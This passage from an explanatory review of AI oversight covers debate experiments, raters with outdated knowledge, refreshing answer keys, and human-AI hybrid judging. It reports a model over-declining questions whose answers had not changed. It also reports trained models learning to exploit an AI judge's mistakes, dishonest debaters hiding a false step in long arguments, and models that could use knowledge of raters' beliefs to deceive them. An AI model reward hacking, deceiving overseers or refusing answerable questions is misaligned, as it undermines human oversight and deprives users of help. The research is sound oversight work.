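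The main score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge worked something out for itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
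| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. The judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while it rejected correct solutions about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Because every pairing had either both of these conditions or neither, the experiment can't show whether one would be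 enough alone. The gain also depended on the prompt's wording. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

The critic's opening statement produced nearly all the gain, so a single critique may do as well as a full debate while using fewer resources. Elasky and colleagues limit this conclusion to judging finished answers, because longer debates might still be useful for training.

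The judge's habits would also matter when facts have changed. Suppose a well-informed critic says that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved and the proof certified. A judge who looks this up will learn that the critic is right, but one who only weighs the critic's word against their own memory may not.

### Judges who start with the wrong answer

A judge who hasn't seen a story has no opinion about it. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges began 91 percent of the debates almost undecided, giving each answer between 45 and 55 percent. A rater with outdated knowledge begins on the wrong side. For a judge who weighs the arguments fairly, the difference follows from Bayes' rule:

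odds after the debate = odds before the debate × how strongly the arguments favor the true answer.

Suppose a debate about the Riemann hypothesis favors the true answer by 4 to 1. The table shows what three judges believe afterward if they all give the arguments that same weight.

| Belief that the hypothesis has been proved, before | Odds before | Odds after | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
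| 30% | 3 to 7 | 12 to 7 | 63% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 4 to 9 | 31% |

The judge who began at 10 percent has moved a long way but still sides with the wrong debater. Real judges may be less fair, and one who is sure the hypothesis is open may take the report of a proof as a sign that this debater makes things up, then discount everything else it says. An experiment that hides a text from undecided judges can show that debate supplies missing information, but not that it overcomes a wrong belief. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test judges with strong prior views.

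The first study of this question, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), used claims about COVID-19. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics. Each person judged several claims before and after hearing from GPT-4o, which had relevant sources to cite. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy.

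The two groups were almost equally accurate before the debates, at 64.2 percent for the mainstream group and 62.0 percent for the skeptics, so a person's general outlook was of little use in predicting whether they were wrong on a particular claim. Their confidence is more informative. Among judges who began with the wrong answer, only a third of those with a confidence of 70 percent or more switched to the right answer after a debate, compared with about 62 percent of those whose confidence was below 40 percent. A rater with outdated knowledge is likely to resemble the confident judges.

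A truthful consultant can be more effective than a debate. Consultants with the right answer persuaded 75 percent of the judges who had started with the wrong one, but consultants with the wrong answer also persuaded 51 percent of the judges who had started with the right one. So if a developer already knows that a fact has changed, telling the raters directly should work better than staging a debate. Debate is more useful when nobody knows which side is right.

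Rahman and colleagues excluded claims whose truth depends heavily on the date, so their study offers little evidence about outdated knowledge. Carro and colleagues come closer to studying it. They chose ten scientific and technical developments, including quantum computers, controlled nuclear fusion and planets around other stars. For each, they wrote one true general statement and one false one, typically that humans had not yet achieved the thing in question. In the exchange about supersonic flight, the false general belief is that no one has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They also wrote pairs of statements about ten narrower subtopics.

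Participants first chose between the general statements, then between two specific ones, and gave their confidence. They then either read a debate about the specific statements between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single consultant, and chose again. They were told not to look anything up. Each person took part in only one session, so nobody could learn from earlier ones. The five experiments had 507 participants in total. The table covers the two simplest, in which judges decided alone and answered the same question before and after the debate or questioning.

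| Method and judge's general belief | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, correct belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, wrong belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, correct belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, wrong belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement for everyone in the debates is statistically significant, but neither belief group's improvement is significant separately after a correction for the study's many comparisons. Debate persuaded people who began with the wrong specific answer at about the same rate in both groups. Of these people, 13 of the 36 with the wrong general belief switched to the right answer, as did 6 of the 18 with the correct general belief. The group with the wrong general belief gained more, 24 points, because more of its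 members began with the wrong answer.

Debate's main advantage over consultancy was that fewer people switched from the right answer to the wrong one. After a debate, 35 percent of those who had begun wrong switched to the right answer, and 11 percent of those who had begun right switched to the wrong one. After a consultancy, the figures were 41 and 44 percent. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, but it raised average confidence from 57 to 73 percent, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 percent after a debate.

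After the debate, people with the wrong belief were still wrong 56 percent of the time. If a developer used their choices as preference labels, the reward model would still learn to prefer the false statement. With only 45 people, though, the true share of mistakes could be somewhat below half. Carro and colleagues also tested majority voting by forming panels of three from people who had read the same debate. Panels in which most members held the correct general belief went from 67 to 83 percent right. Those in which most held the wrong one went from 19 to 42 percent, so the majority was still usually wrong.

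Some of the false general beliefs were once correct. According to the study's materials, the first public exascale computer, which can do a billion billion calculations per second, appeared in 2022. Someone who learned in 2021 that no such computer existed would have outdated knowledge. But supersonic airliners have existed since before many of the participants were born. The researchers didn't ask where people's beliefs came from, and they chose topics that most people know little about. Average confidence before the debate was 58 percent, so many participants were probably guessing. The study therefore mixes outdated knowledge with missing knowledge, and it may overestimate how easily debate would persuade a rater who has known for decades that the Riemann hypothesis is open.

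AI judges gave more mixed results than the paper's title suggests. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after the debates, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. When Carro and colleagues instructed judges to hold the false general belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5 to 20.2 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent and GPT-5.2 from 16.7 to 5.6 percent.

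These models were playing a role. They probably had the correct facts from training, and their instructions were to answer from the assigned viewpoint but change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model whose training ended before a fact changed, by contrast, would hold the old version without being instructed to. Nobody has yet run the equivalent debate experiment with such a model.

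### Wider gaps and longer arguments

As models improve, the debaters may pull further ahead of the judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this gap with Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. These follow the same formula as a reward model's Bradley-Terry scores, on a different scale. A judge 100 points ahead of the debaters picks the right side 64 percent of the time. A judge's success depended mostly on the judge's own ability. On three of four question sets, more capable judges had higher scores, but more capable debaters did not. This makes sense, since a better debater for the wrong answer faces an equally improved opponent.

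Engels and colleagues used these results to estimate how well a weak judge could oversee a model 400 points stronger in general ability, a gap at which the stronger player normally wins about ten games in eleven. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which each approved model goes on to judge a somewhat stronger one. The estimated success rate for debate was 51.7 percent, the best of the four oversight games they studied but only slightly above the 50 percent a judge would get by tossing a coin. The estimate extends trends from simple question sets and may not hold for other tasks.

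Better arguments on both sides can help a judge, provided the judge can still follow them. When Michael and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with skilled people, judges' accuracy rose from 78 to 84 percent in debates but fell from 80 to 74 percent in consultancies. Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger AI debaters made judges slightly more accurate.

That condition may fail. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false. The opponent can tell that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step. A judge who checks ten steps at random has only a 1 percent chance of finding it. To the judge, the argument looks the same as a sound one of the same length, and rejecting every long argument would mean rejecting the sound ones too. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. It doesn't arise when a program can check every step, as with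 Alpöge's proof, but most arguments can't be checked that way.

Theorists have tried to design debates that avoid this problem. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, one model breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so the second model doesn't have to locate the exact mistake. The method's guarantee depends on assumptions about the argument, including that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Elasky and colleagues note that the original analysis of the problem assumes a different kind of debate from theirs. A proposer in their setup could still write a program with a flaw that the critic fails to find.

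Michael and colleagues reply more modestly that a judge who can't follow an argument should at least remain unsure. A developer could then discard the label or send the question to an expert. But their judges were too confident for this to work reliably. When judges were at least 95 percent sure after a debate between people, they were right 88 percent of the time.

All these experiments test debate for judging answers, not for training models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used it for training on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model being trained soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its real accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable, and the model reached a higher accuracy. The critic can also learn to exploit the judge, however, unless the developers constrain it. For example, if the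 judge believed that the Riemann hypothesis was still open, a critic trained to win would learn to object to every report of a proof.

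## Keeping raters and reference answers up to date

Once a developer knows which facts have changed, it can easily inform raters and correct the answer key. Finding those facts takes more work, because a large test set contains thousands of facts and most are still true. Proposals for keeping raters and answer keys current differ in what they update, how often, and who or what does the updating.

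### Reference answers with a date

A developer can't tell how old a reference answer is unless someone recorded when it was true. A useful record would contain the question, the answer, a source, the date of the last check and a date for the next one. If the question itself includes a date, the answer hardly needs checking again. The answer to "Which country has the most people?" has changed since 2020, but the answer to "Which country had the most people in 2015?" should stay the same. However, the dated question doesn't test whether a model's knowledge is current.

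Early efforts to keep test questions and answers current relied on people. According to *OKBench* (2025), FreshQA has a fixed set of about 600 questions whose answers people regularly update, while RealTime QA takes around 30 new questions a week from news quizzes. *OKBench* automates the writing of new multiple-choice questions, so a developer can produce a fresh set on demand.

*LiveSearch* (2026), a test for AI agents that search for financial information, stores a program with each question instead of a fixed answer. Running the program on current financial data produces the reference answer. A language model helps select the programs and write the questions, but the daily refresh only requires rerunning the programs. If a question asks for a company's latest closing share price, one model answering on Monday and another answering on Friday can give different answers and both be right.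 *LiveSearch* therefore records each comparison as a question, a time and the correct answer at that time.

Once the programs exist, updating the answers should take little work. But this works only for facts in a database that someone maintains, and any error in the database carries over to the answer key.

*LiveSearchBench* (2025) covers a wider range of facts. It compares two copies of Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit, from different dates and builds questions from entries that are new or different in the later copy. It keeps a question only if a search of the later copy returns exactly one answer. Developers could use the same comparison to repair older test sets by having a person check a reference answer whenever the matching entry changes. They would still miss facts that Wikidata lacks or that its volunteers haven't updated.

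None of this suits a question that nobody has answered yet. *UQ* (2025) contains only unsolved questions, many from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Its maintainers check for new accepted answers on Stack Exchange and on *UQ*'s own site, which also takes answers from models, and they may replace a question that has one. For the Riemann hypothesis, the equivalent would be to watch where mathematicians announce and verify proofs.

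To test whether any of these methods works, a developer can have someone who does not run the refresh check a random sample of the reference answers against current sources. If 4 of 200 answers are outdated, the rate for the whole set is probably between 0.5 and 5 percent.

### Predicting how long an answer will last

Checking every answer often is wasteful if most stay correct for decades. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) trained a language model to predict how long a fact will stay true. The training examples came from dated facts in Wikidata and from news stories that mention a length of time, such as a footballer's 12-month contract. They tested the model on 322 questions people had typed into a search engine, each paired with its correct answers in 2018 and 2021. About 49 percent of the answers had changed between those years.

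The predictions were within three years of the true duration for 65 percent of the facts, compared with 11 percent for a method that always predicted the average. The mean error was still more than eight years, so some predictions must have been far off.

Zhang and Choi used the predictions to lower a model's confidence in old answers:

adjusted confidence = original confidence × chance that the fact lasts at least as long as the time since training.

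If a model is 90 percent confident in an answer it learned three years ago, and such facts have a 40 percent chance of staying true for three years, the adjusted confidence is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36 percent. For T5, an older language model, this adjustment cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 27 to 13 percentage points.

They also used the predictions to decide when to look up a fact. If the fact was predicted to be at least 50 percent likely to have changed, a second system searched a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. Otherwise, T5 answered from memory.

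| Method | Correct in 2021 | Questions looked up |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer from memory | 17.4% | 0% |
| Always look it up | 19.6% | 100% |
| Look it up if a change is likely | 20.5% | 46% |

All the scores are low because the models were weak, and the last two rows differ by about three questions. But the selective method did at least as well with fewer than half the searches. A general warning that knowledge may be out of date is less useful. When Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4 the questions, it declined to answer 95 percent of those whose answers had changed, but also 79 percent of those whose answers had not.

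Their method ignores the date on which an answer became true. The answer to "Where were the last Summer Olympics?" usually lasts four years, but if someone records it three years after the Games, it has only one year left. The pace of change can also vary. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) labels 4,891 questions with the expected time until the answer changes and whether that time depends on circumstances. For example, the leader in a vote count may change every hour on election night but not after the result. A sensible schedule would add checks around known events such as elections or new editions of medical guidelines.

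An AI judge's internal activations may show when its knowledge is out of date. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six open models about people and companies in roles that often change hands, such as heads of government, team coaches and owners. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations whether a fact had changed since the model was trained. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.83 to 0.95. Methods based on the model's uncertainty or on signs that its answer was wrong scored only 0.49 to 0.57, because outdated answers looked about as certain as current ones.

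A model's activations can't contain information about events after its training, so the classifier presumably detects either that the model's information is old for the date in the question or that this kind of fact was due to change. An AI judge could use it to decide when to search. The classifier may not work for a fact that stood for 167 years, as the open status of the Riemann hypothesis did. Developers also have no comparable way to read a human rater's beliefs.

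### A schedule for checking

Suppose a developer has 1,000 reference answers and can afford 2,000 checks a year. If each takes ten minutes, that is about 333 hours of work. The answers fall into groups that last 1, 4 or 36 years on average, and the changes come at random. If the time between checks is T and the average lifetime is L, the share of answers in a group that are outdated at a typical moment is

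1 − (1 − exp(−T/L)) / (T/L).

When T is much shorter than L, this is close to T/(2L), because changes fall, on average, halfway between two checks. The table compares three ways to allocate the same 2,000 checks. Each cell gives the time between checks and the expected number of outdated answers.

| Average lifetime | Answers | Same interval for all | In proportion to speed of change | Square-root rule |
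|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 | 6 months: 21.3 | 33 days: 4.4 | 2 months: 7.9 |
| 4 years | 250 | 6 months: 15.0 | 4.3 months: 11.0 | 4 months: 10.1 |
| 36 years | 650 | 6 months: 4.5 | 3.25 years: 28.5 | 1 year: 8.9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 41 | 44 | 27 |

Under the square-root rule, a developer checks a fact twice as often if it changes four times as fast. This reduces the number of outdated answers by about a third compared with equal intervals, and is close to the best possible schedule when the intervals are short compared with how long the answers stay correct. Checking such a fact four times as often does slightly worse than equal intervals, because it spends more than half the checks on the 100 most volatile answers and leaves the 650 stable ones unchecked for over three years. A developer who cares more about some questions than others could check those more often.

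Each round of checks also tests the predicted lifetimes. In the group predicted to last a year on average, about 15 of the 100 answers should change between checks two months apart. If 30 change, the answers last less than six months on average, and the developer should check them more often.

The Riemann hypothesis would belong with the stable facts, so after the proof appeared, the outdated answer might have stayed in the test set for almost a year. The schedule therefore needs a way to catch unexpected changes. An easy one would be to request an immediate check whenever several models with search tools contradict the same reference answer. This would raise some false alarms, but a person would make the final decision.

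### Raters who can look things up

Human raters need current facts when they judge an answer. The simplest remedy is to give them a search engine, but a rater who is sure that the Riemann hypothesis is open has no reason to use it. A better rule would apply whenever a program flags a question as time-sensitive, however sure the rater is. The rater would have to open a recent source before rejecting an answer as false, and record the source and its date.

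Flagging time-sensitive questions reduces the time raters spend searching. At three minutes per search, looking up all of 10,000 comparisons would take 500 hours. If 5 percent of the questions are time-sensitive, looking up only those would take 25 hours. To measure the benefit, the developer could apply the rule to a randomly chosen half of the raters and compare how the two halves judge facts known to have changed.

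The raters in Jain and colleagues' study made many mistakes even with web search, and the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment gained nothing from their research. But these people mostly lacked expertise. When a fact has simply changed, one search may be enough, provided the source is current.

Another option is to recruit people who learn of changes through their daily work, such as doctors who still treat patients. AI companies now buy professional labor on a large scale. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells them training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, so many of them probably do this work part-time. The $4 million covers all the training data they produce, not only ratings.

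Part-time raters may find it easier to keep their knowledge current. A doctor who leaves practice to rate answers full-time will no longer learn about new guidelines from colleagues or patients. But practicing doctors can also be out of date, as the German survey of physicians' knowledge of guidelines showed. A developer would have to ask when a rater last did the work in question, and then test what they know.

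### Testing raters again

Developers often test raters before hiring them, and could repeat the test every few months. To detect outdated knowledge, the test should include facts in the rater's field that have changed since the last test. It also needs facts that have not changed, because otherwise a rater could pass by always choosing the newer-sounding answer. Testing 500 raters for 15 minutes each would take 125 hours of their time, plus the time needed to write new questions. Developers could send raters who miss a change a short notice about it instead of firing them.

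The answer key for such a test has to be current, or the best-informed raters will fail. The real measure of success is whether raters make fewer mistakes about changed facts in their ordinary ratings, since they can study for a test, score better, and then forget what they learned.

Repeated testing has a long history in medicine, though the comparison with raters is indirect. The American Board of Internal Medicine, which certifies specialists in general adult medicine, required doctors it certified from 1990 on to pass a new exam every ten years, while doctors with older certificates kept them for life. Two studies in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2014 compared these groups. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues studied the patients of doctors certified in 1991 and 1989. The requirement did not detectably affect the growth in hospital admissions that good outpatient care can often prevent,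 although costs grew slightly less with it. Hayes, Jackson and colleagues compared 105 doctors from the two groups and found no significant differences on ten measures of the quality of care.

These results give little reason to expect an exam every ten years to help much. They are weaker evidence on whether testing keeps knowledge current, because both studies measured patient care, which depends on many other things. Ten years is also a long time in medicine, where by one estimate half of guidelines are outdated after about six. A doctor could pass the exam, miss the next change in a guideline, and not be tested again for years. Short, frequent tests on recent changes might work better for raters, but the studies of doctors don't provide evidence for that.

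### Teaching people what a model has learned

Search and exams can only spread knowledge that some people already have, but a model may have learned something that no person knows. A rater who can't judge it lacks expertise that may be available only from the model.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this in chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and became stronger than any person. Before each move, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers recorded its internal activations along the continuation it preferred and along weaker ones, and looked for a direction v in the activations such that

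v · (activations on the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations on the weaker line)

at every step. Among the directions that satisfied this, they chose one that used as few of the activations as possible, and treated it as a candidate concept.

The researchers tried to teach each candidate concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves, then tested that version on new positions. They removed the 97.6 percent of concepts that failed this test. They then removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts because patterns from human games explained them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did.

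Four leading grandmasters took part. Schut and colleagues name them in a 2023 version of the paper as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four concepts without being told what they were. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

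| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away. The pawn's advance would weaken the opponent's king and allow a queen sacrifice several moves later. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the square where it would end up. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of four afterward.

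Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because if eight gains, three ties and two losses produce a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts can't be below about 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

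The paper describes no comparison group of players who solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson. The second set may have been easier by chance, although the researchers assigned the puzzles at random. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general instead of teaching them particular concepts. They call the study a proof of concept.

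The 2023 version reports that after the lesson, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one, perhaps because they were more used to other strategies. A rater who has read about a change could likewise fall back on the old answer.

The scoring is a more serious limitation for oversight. The players got better at agreeing with AlphaZero, which is a good standard in chess because AlphaZero is very strong and other programs can check its moves. An overseer also has to notice when the model is wrong. Raters who learn a subject from the model they supervise could pick up its mistakes, approve outputs that contain them, and feel better qualified than before. A test of such training would have to include cases where the model teaches something wrong.

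Unlike AlphaZero, which can only show its moves, a language model can explain itself and answer questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models should actively help people understand them. During a conversation, the model would work out what a person knows and misunderstands, offer explanations without waiting for questions, and adapt them to the person's replies. In one imagined use, a model trained on a project's whole history, including failed experiments, would tell the developers what they have overlooked.

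A similar model could brief raters. If a rater's comments suggest they think the Riemann hypothesis is still open, the model could show them the certification of the proof. The rater could then check the source without trusting the model. There may be no such source for information that only the model has.

Kim and colleagues propose the method but report no experiment, and they accept that it is less suitable for high-stakes safety work, where a model might be deceptive. A model that knows what a rater believes could also use this knowledge to make its mistakes convincing. They suggest that researchers could question a model while altering its internal activations, because a deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers observe. The method is also hard to evaluate because every person has a different conversation. Kim and colleagues recommend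 measuring practical results, such as whether people fix a model's faults faster. For raters, the obvious measure would be how many planted mistakes they catch before and after the conversations.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test can also become useless even if its reference answers haven't gone out of date, because models get nearly everything right. If a model scores 95 percent and the reference answers to the other 5 percent of questions are wrong, a better model can score higher only by repeating those errors. The developer then needs harder questions and people who can answer them.

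METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had to replace its tasks because they were too short to measure the most capable models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. Such tasks can show that a model's time horizon exceeds eight hours, but not by how much.

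In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's newer evidence on public models and conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR has added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In METR's original results, the length of tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months. At that rate, making the tasks four times as long keeps a test useful for only about eight more months.

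Longer tasks are expensive because people have to attempt them too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates the cost of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

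The human standard used to judge a model may itself be uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that nobody completed some of METR's tasks, so METR had to estimate how long a person would need. METR also based its measured times on successful attempts only. Taking failed attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changes by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the pace of improvement is better established than the horizons themselves. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

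METR's new tasks also include some whose results no program can check. In one, Newsroom America reports, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models still have room to improve on these tasks, but the results depend on what the human scorers know. A researcher who hasn't kept up with what current models can do might reject a design as too hard, or approve one that is already too easy.

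## Sharing the judgment with AI assistants and proof checkers

When human scorers don't know enough to grade a model's work, a developer can hand part of the judging to a machine. At Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In *rater assistance*, an AI gathers information or points out flaws, and a person gives the verdict. In *hybridization*, people and an AI judge work separately, and a rule determines whose verdict counts for each item.

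The task was to check the 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers mentioned in the first section. The AI judge split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and then rated the whole sentence. The researchers ran the judge 50 times per sentence and took the most common rating. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that rating, so if 31 of 50 valid runs agreed, the confidence was 0.62.

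The AI's rating counted when the confidence was above 0.62, and the majority vote of the human raters counted otherwise. The figures in the first row follow from those in the other two rows.

| Sentences | Number | AI judge | Human majority | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% | about 92% |
| AI confidence of 0.62 or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
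| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |

The hybrid beat both the people and the AI, but it beat the AI alone by only 1.6 points because people decided just 15 percent of the sentences. The researchers picked the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they reported results for, so the gain on new sentences would probably be a little smaller.

### Help that misleads

Jain and colleagues then tested nine forms of assistance on the sentences where the AI was unsure. On these sentences, the AI was less accurate than unaided raters, who were right 69.3 percent of the time. Only one form of assistance clearly improved the raters' accuracy, to 73.3 percent. It showed them the search results and selected quotations but none of the AI's reasoning or conclusions.

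The table shows why the other forms did worse. It separates the sentences that the AI rated correctly from those it got wrong.

| What raters saw | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and ratings | 86% | Clearly worse than with no help |
| The same, plus the AI's confidence | 84% | Clearly worse than with no help |
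| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and ratings followed it when it was right and also when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, and it also occurred when raters saw only the AI's overall rating and its confidence. The overall rating on its own had no clear harmful effect. (The two figures for unaided raters average to about 67 percent, not 69.3, so the exact benefit of the quotations is uncertain.)

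Quotations should help a rater whose knowledge is outdated, since the rater can check a source instead of choosing between the AI's word and their own memory. The experiment didn't test this, because the researchers didn't look for such raters.

In a further round, majority votes by raters who saw the quotations were right on 84.5 percent of the unsure sentences, which raised the hybrid's overall accuracy to 91.3 percent. Some of this gain may have come from practice, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again. By the last round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Showing raters the quotations no longer helped, and showing them the full display, with ratings and confidence, made them less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether the assistance helps.

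### Earlier critics and fact checkers

In the 2024 paper *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a team at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out faults in code. People had deliberately inserted bugs into some of the training programs, so the team knew what a good critique should mention. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but a person working with it did not find more bugs than CriticGPT did alone. The person mainly helped by filtering out some of the faults that CriticGPT had invented. In later experiments with AI judges, such as those by Elasky and colleagues, a critic helped when it was better than the judge and the judge tested its objections.

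*Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024), from Google DeepMind, compared crowd workers with an AI that split long answers into single facts and searched Google for each one. The AI cost less than a twentieth as much as the crowd workers and agreed with them on 72 percent of about 16,000 facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with the AI in 76. But a review of disagreements can't reveal an outdated belief that the AI and the crowd workers share.

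### When routing stops helping

Hybridization needs a set of items on which people do better than the AI, and a way to recognize those items in advance. Suppose an AI and a person each judge the same 1,000 answers. The AI's verdict is used for the 800 answers it is sure about, and the person's verdict is used for the other 200. The table shows how many verdicts are correct.

| Who decides | AI sure (800) | AI unsure (200) | Total correct |
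|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 640 | 150 | 790 |
| Early AI judge alone | 760 | 110 | 870 |
| Early AI judge and person | 760 | 150 | 910 |
| Later AI judge alone | 760 | 160 | 920 |
| Later AI judge and person | 760 | 150 | 910 |

With the early AI judge, combining the person and the AI gives more correct verdicts than either gives alone. The later judge is better only on the answers it is unsure about, but that alone turns the gain of 40 correct verdicts from combining them into a loss of 10.

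The person may still know things that the later judge doesn't. Suppose the judge gets 160 of the 200 answers in the unsure group right and 40 wrong, while the person is right about 25 of those 40 and wrong about 35 of the 160. Someone who could tell which of the two to trust whenever they disagreed would get 185 of the 200 right. The rule can't do this, because the AI's confidence is the same in all of these cases.

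*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) combined people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on tasks that included answering exam questions, reading long texts and detecting deception. The hybrid was right 69.3 percent of the time, compared with 68.9 percent for the model alone. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 percent of items, and the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

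Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found more room to improve accuracy by combining people and AI, but their hybrids still didn't improve it on average. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as plans by AI agents that might be unsafe. Groups of three people were right 62.5 percent of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 65.3 percent. The people were right on 12.7 percent of all items where Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 78 percent. Across 260 combinations of tasks, models and ways to measure confidence, even hybrids that used the best rule for choosing between them averaged 0.3 points below the better of the people or the AI alone.

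People corrected Sonnet's mistakes less often when they had its help. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, people who worked alone were right 36.7 percent of the time, while those who saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short explanation, were right 20.6 percent of the time. On the questions that Sonnet got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help. The average for all questions therefore hardly changed, and a developer who looked only at that average would have missed the loss. The study did not assign people to groups at random, so some of the difference may have other causes.

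The largest drop on any one task, 26.3 points, came on a set of factual questions for which the assistant suggested answers from memory, without a search tool. Relying on such suggestions may be risky when facts have changed, although neither study measured how many mistakes came from outdated knowledge rather than missing expertise.

A rule based on confidence would also fail if the AI judge were outdated. If the judge's training ended before November 2026 and it can't search, it may label the Riemann hypothesis open in all 50 runs. Its confidence would then be 1, so the rule would never send the question to a person. AI judges would also have to follow the rule suggested for human raters, that time-sensitive questions always need a current source.

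Some of the researchers behind this work have since left Google DeepMind to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit with an initial grant of $11 million. It plans to spend its first six months trying to build better judges by combining people and AI.

### Errors that the assistant shares with the model

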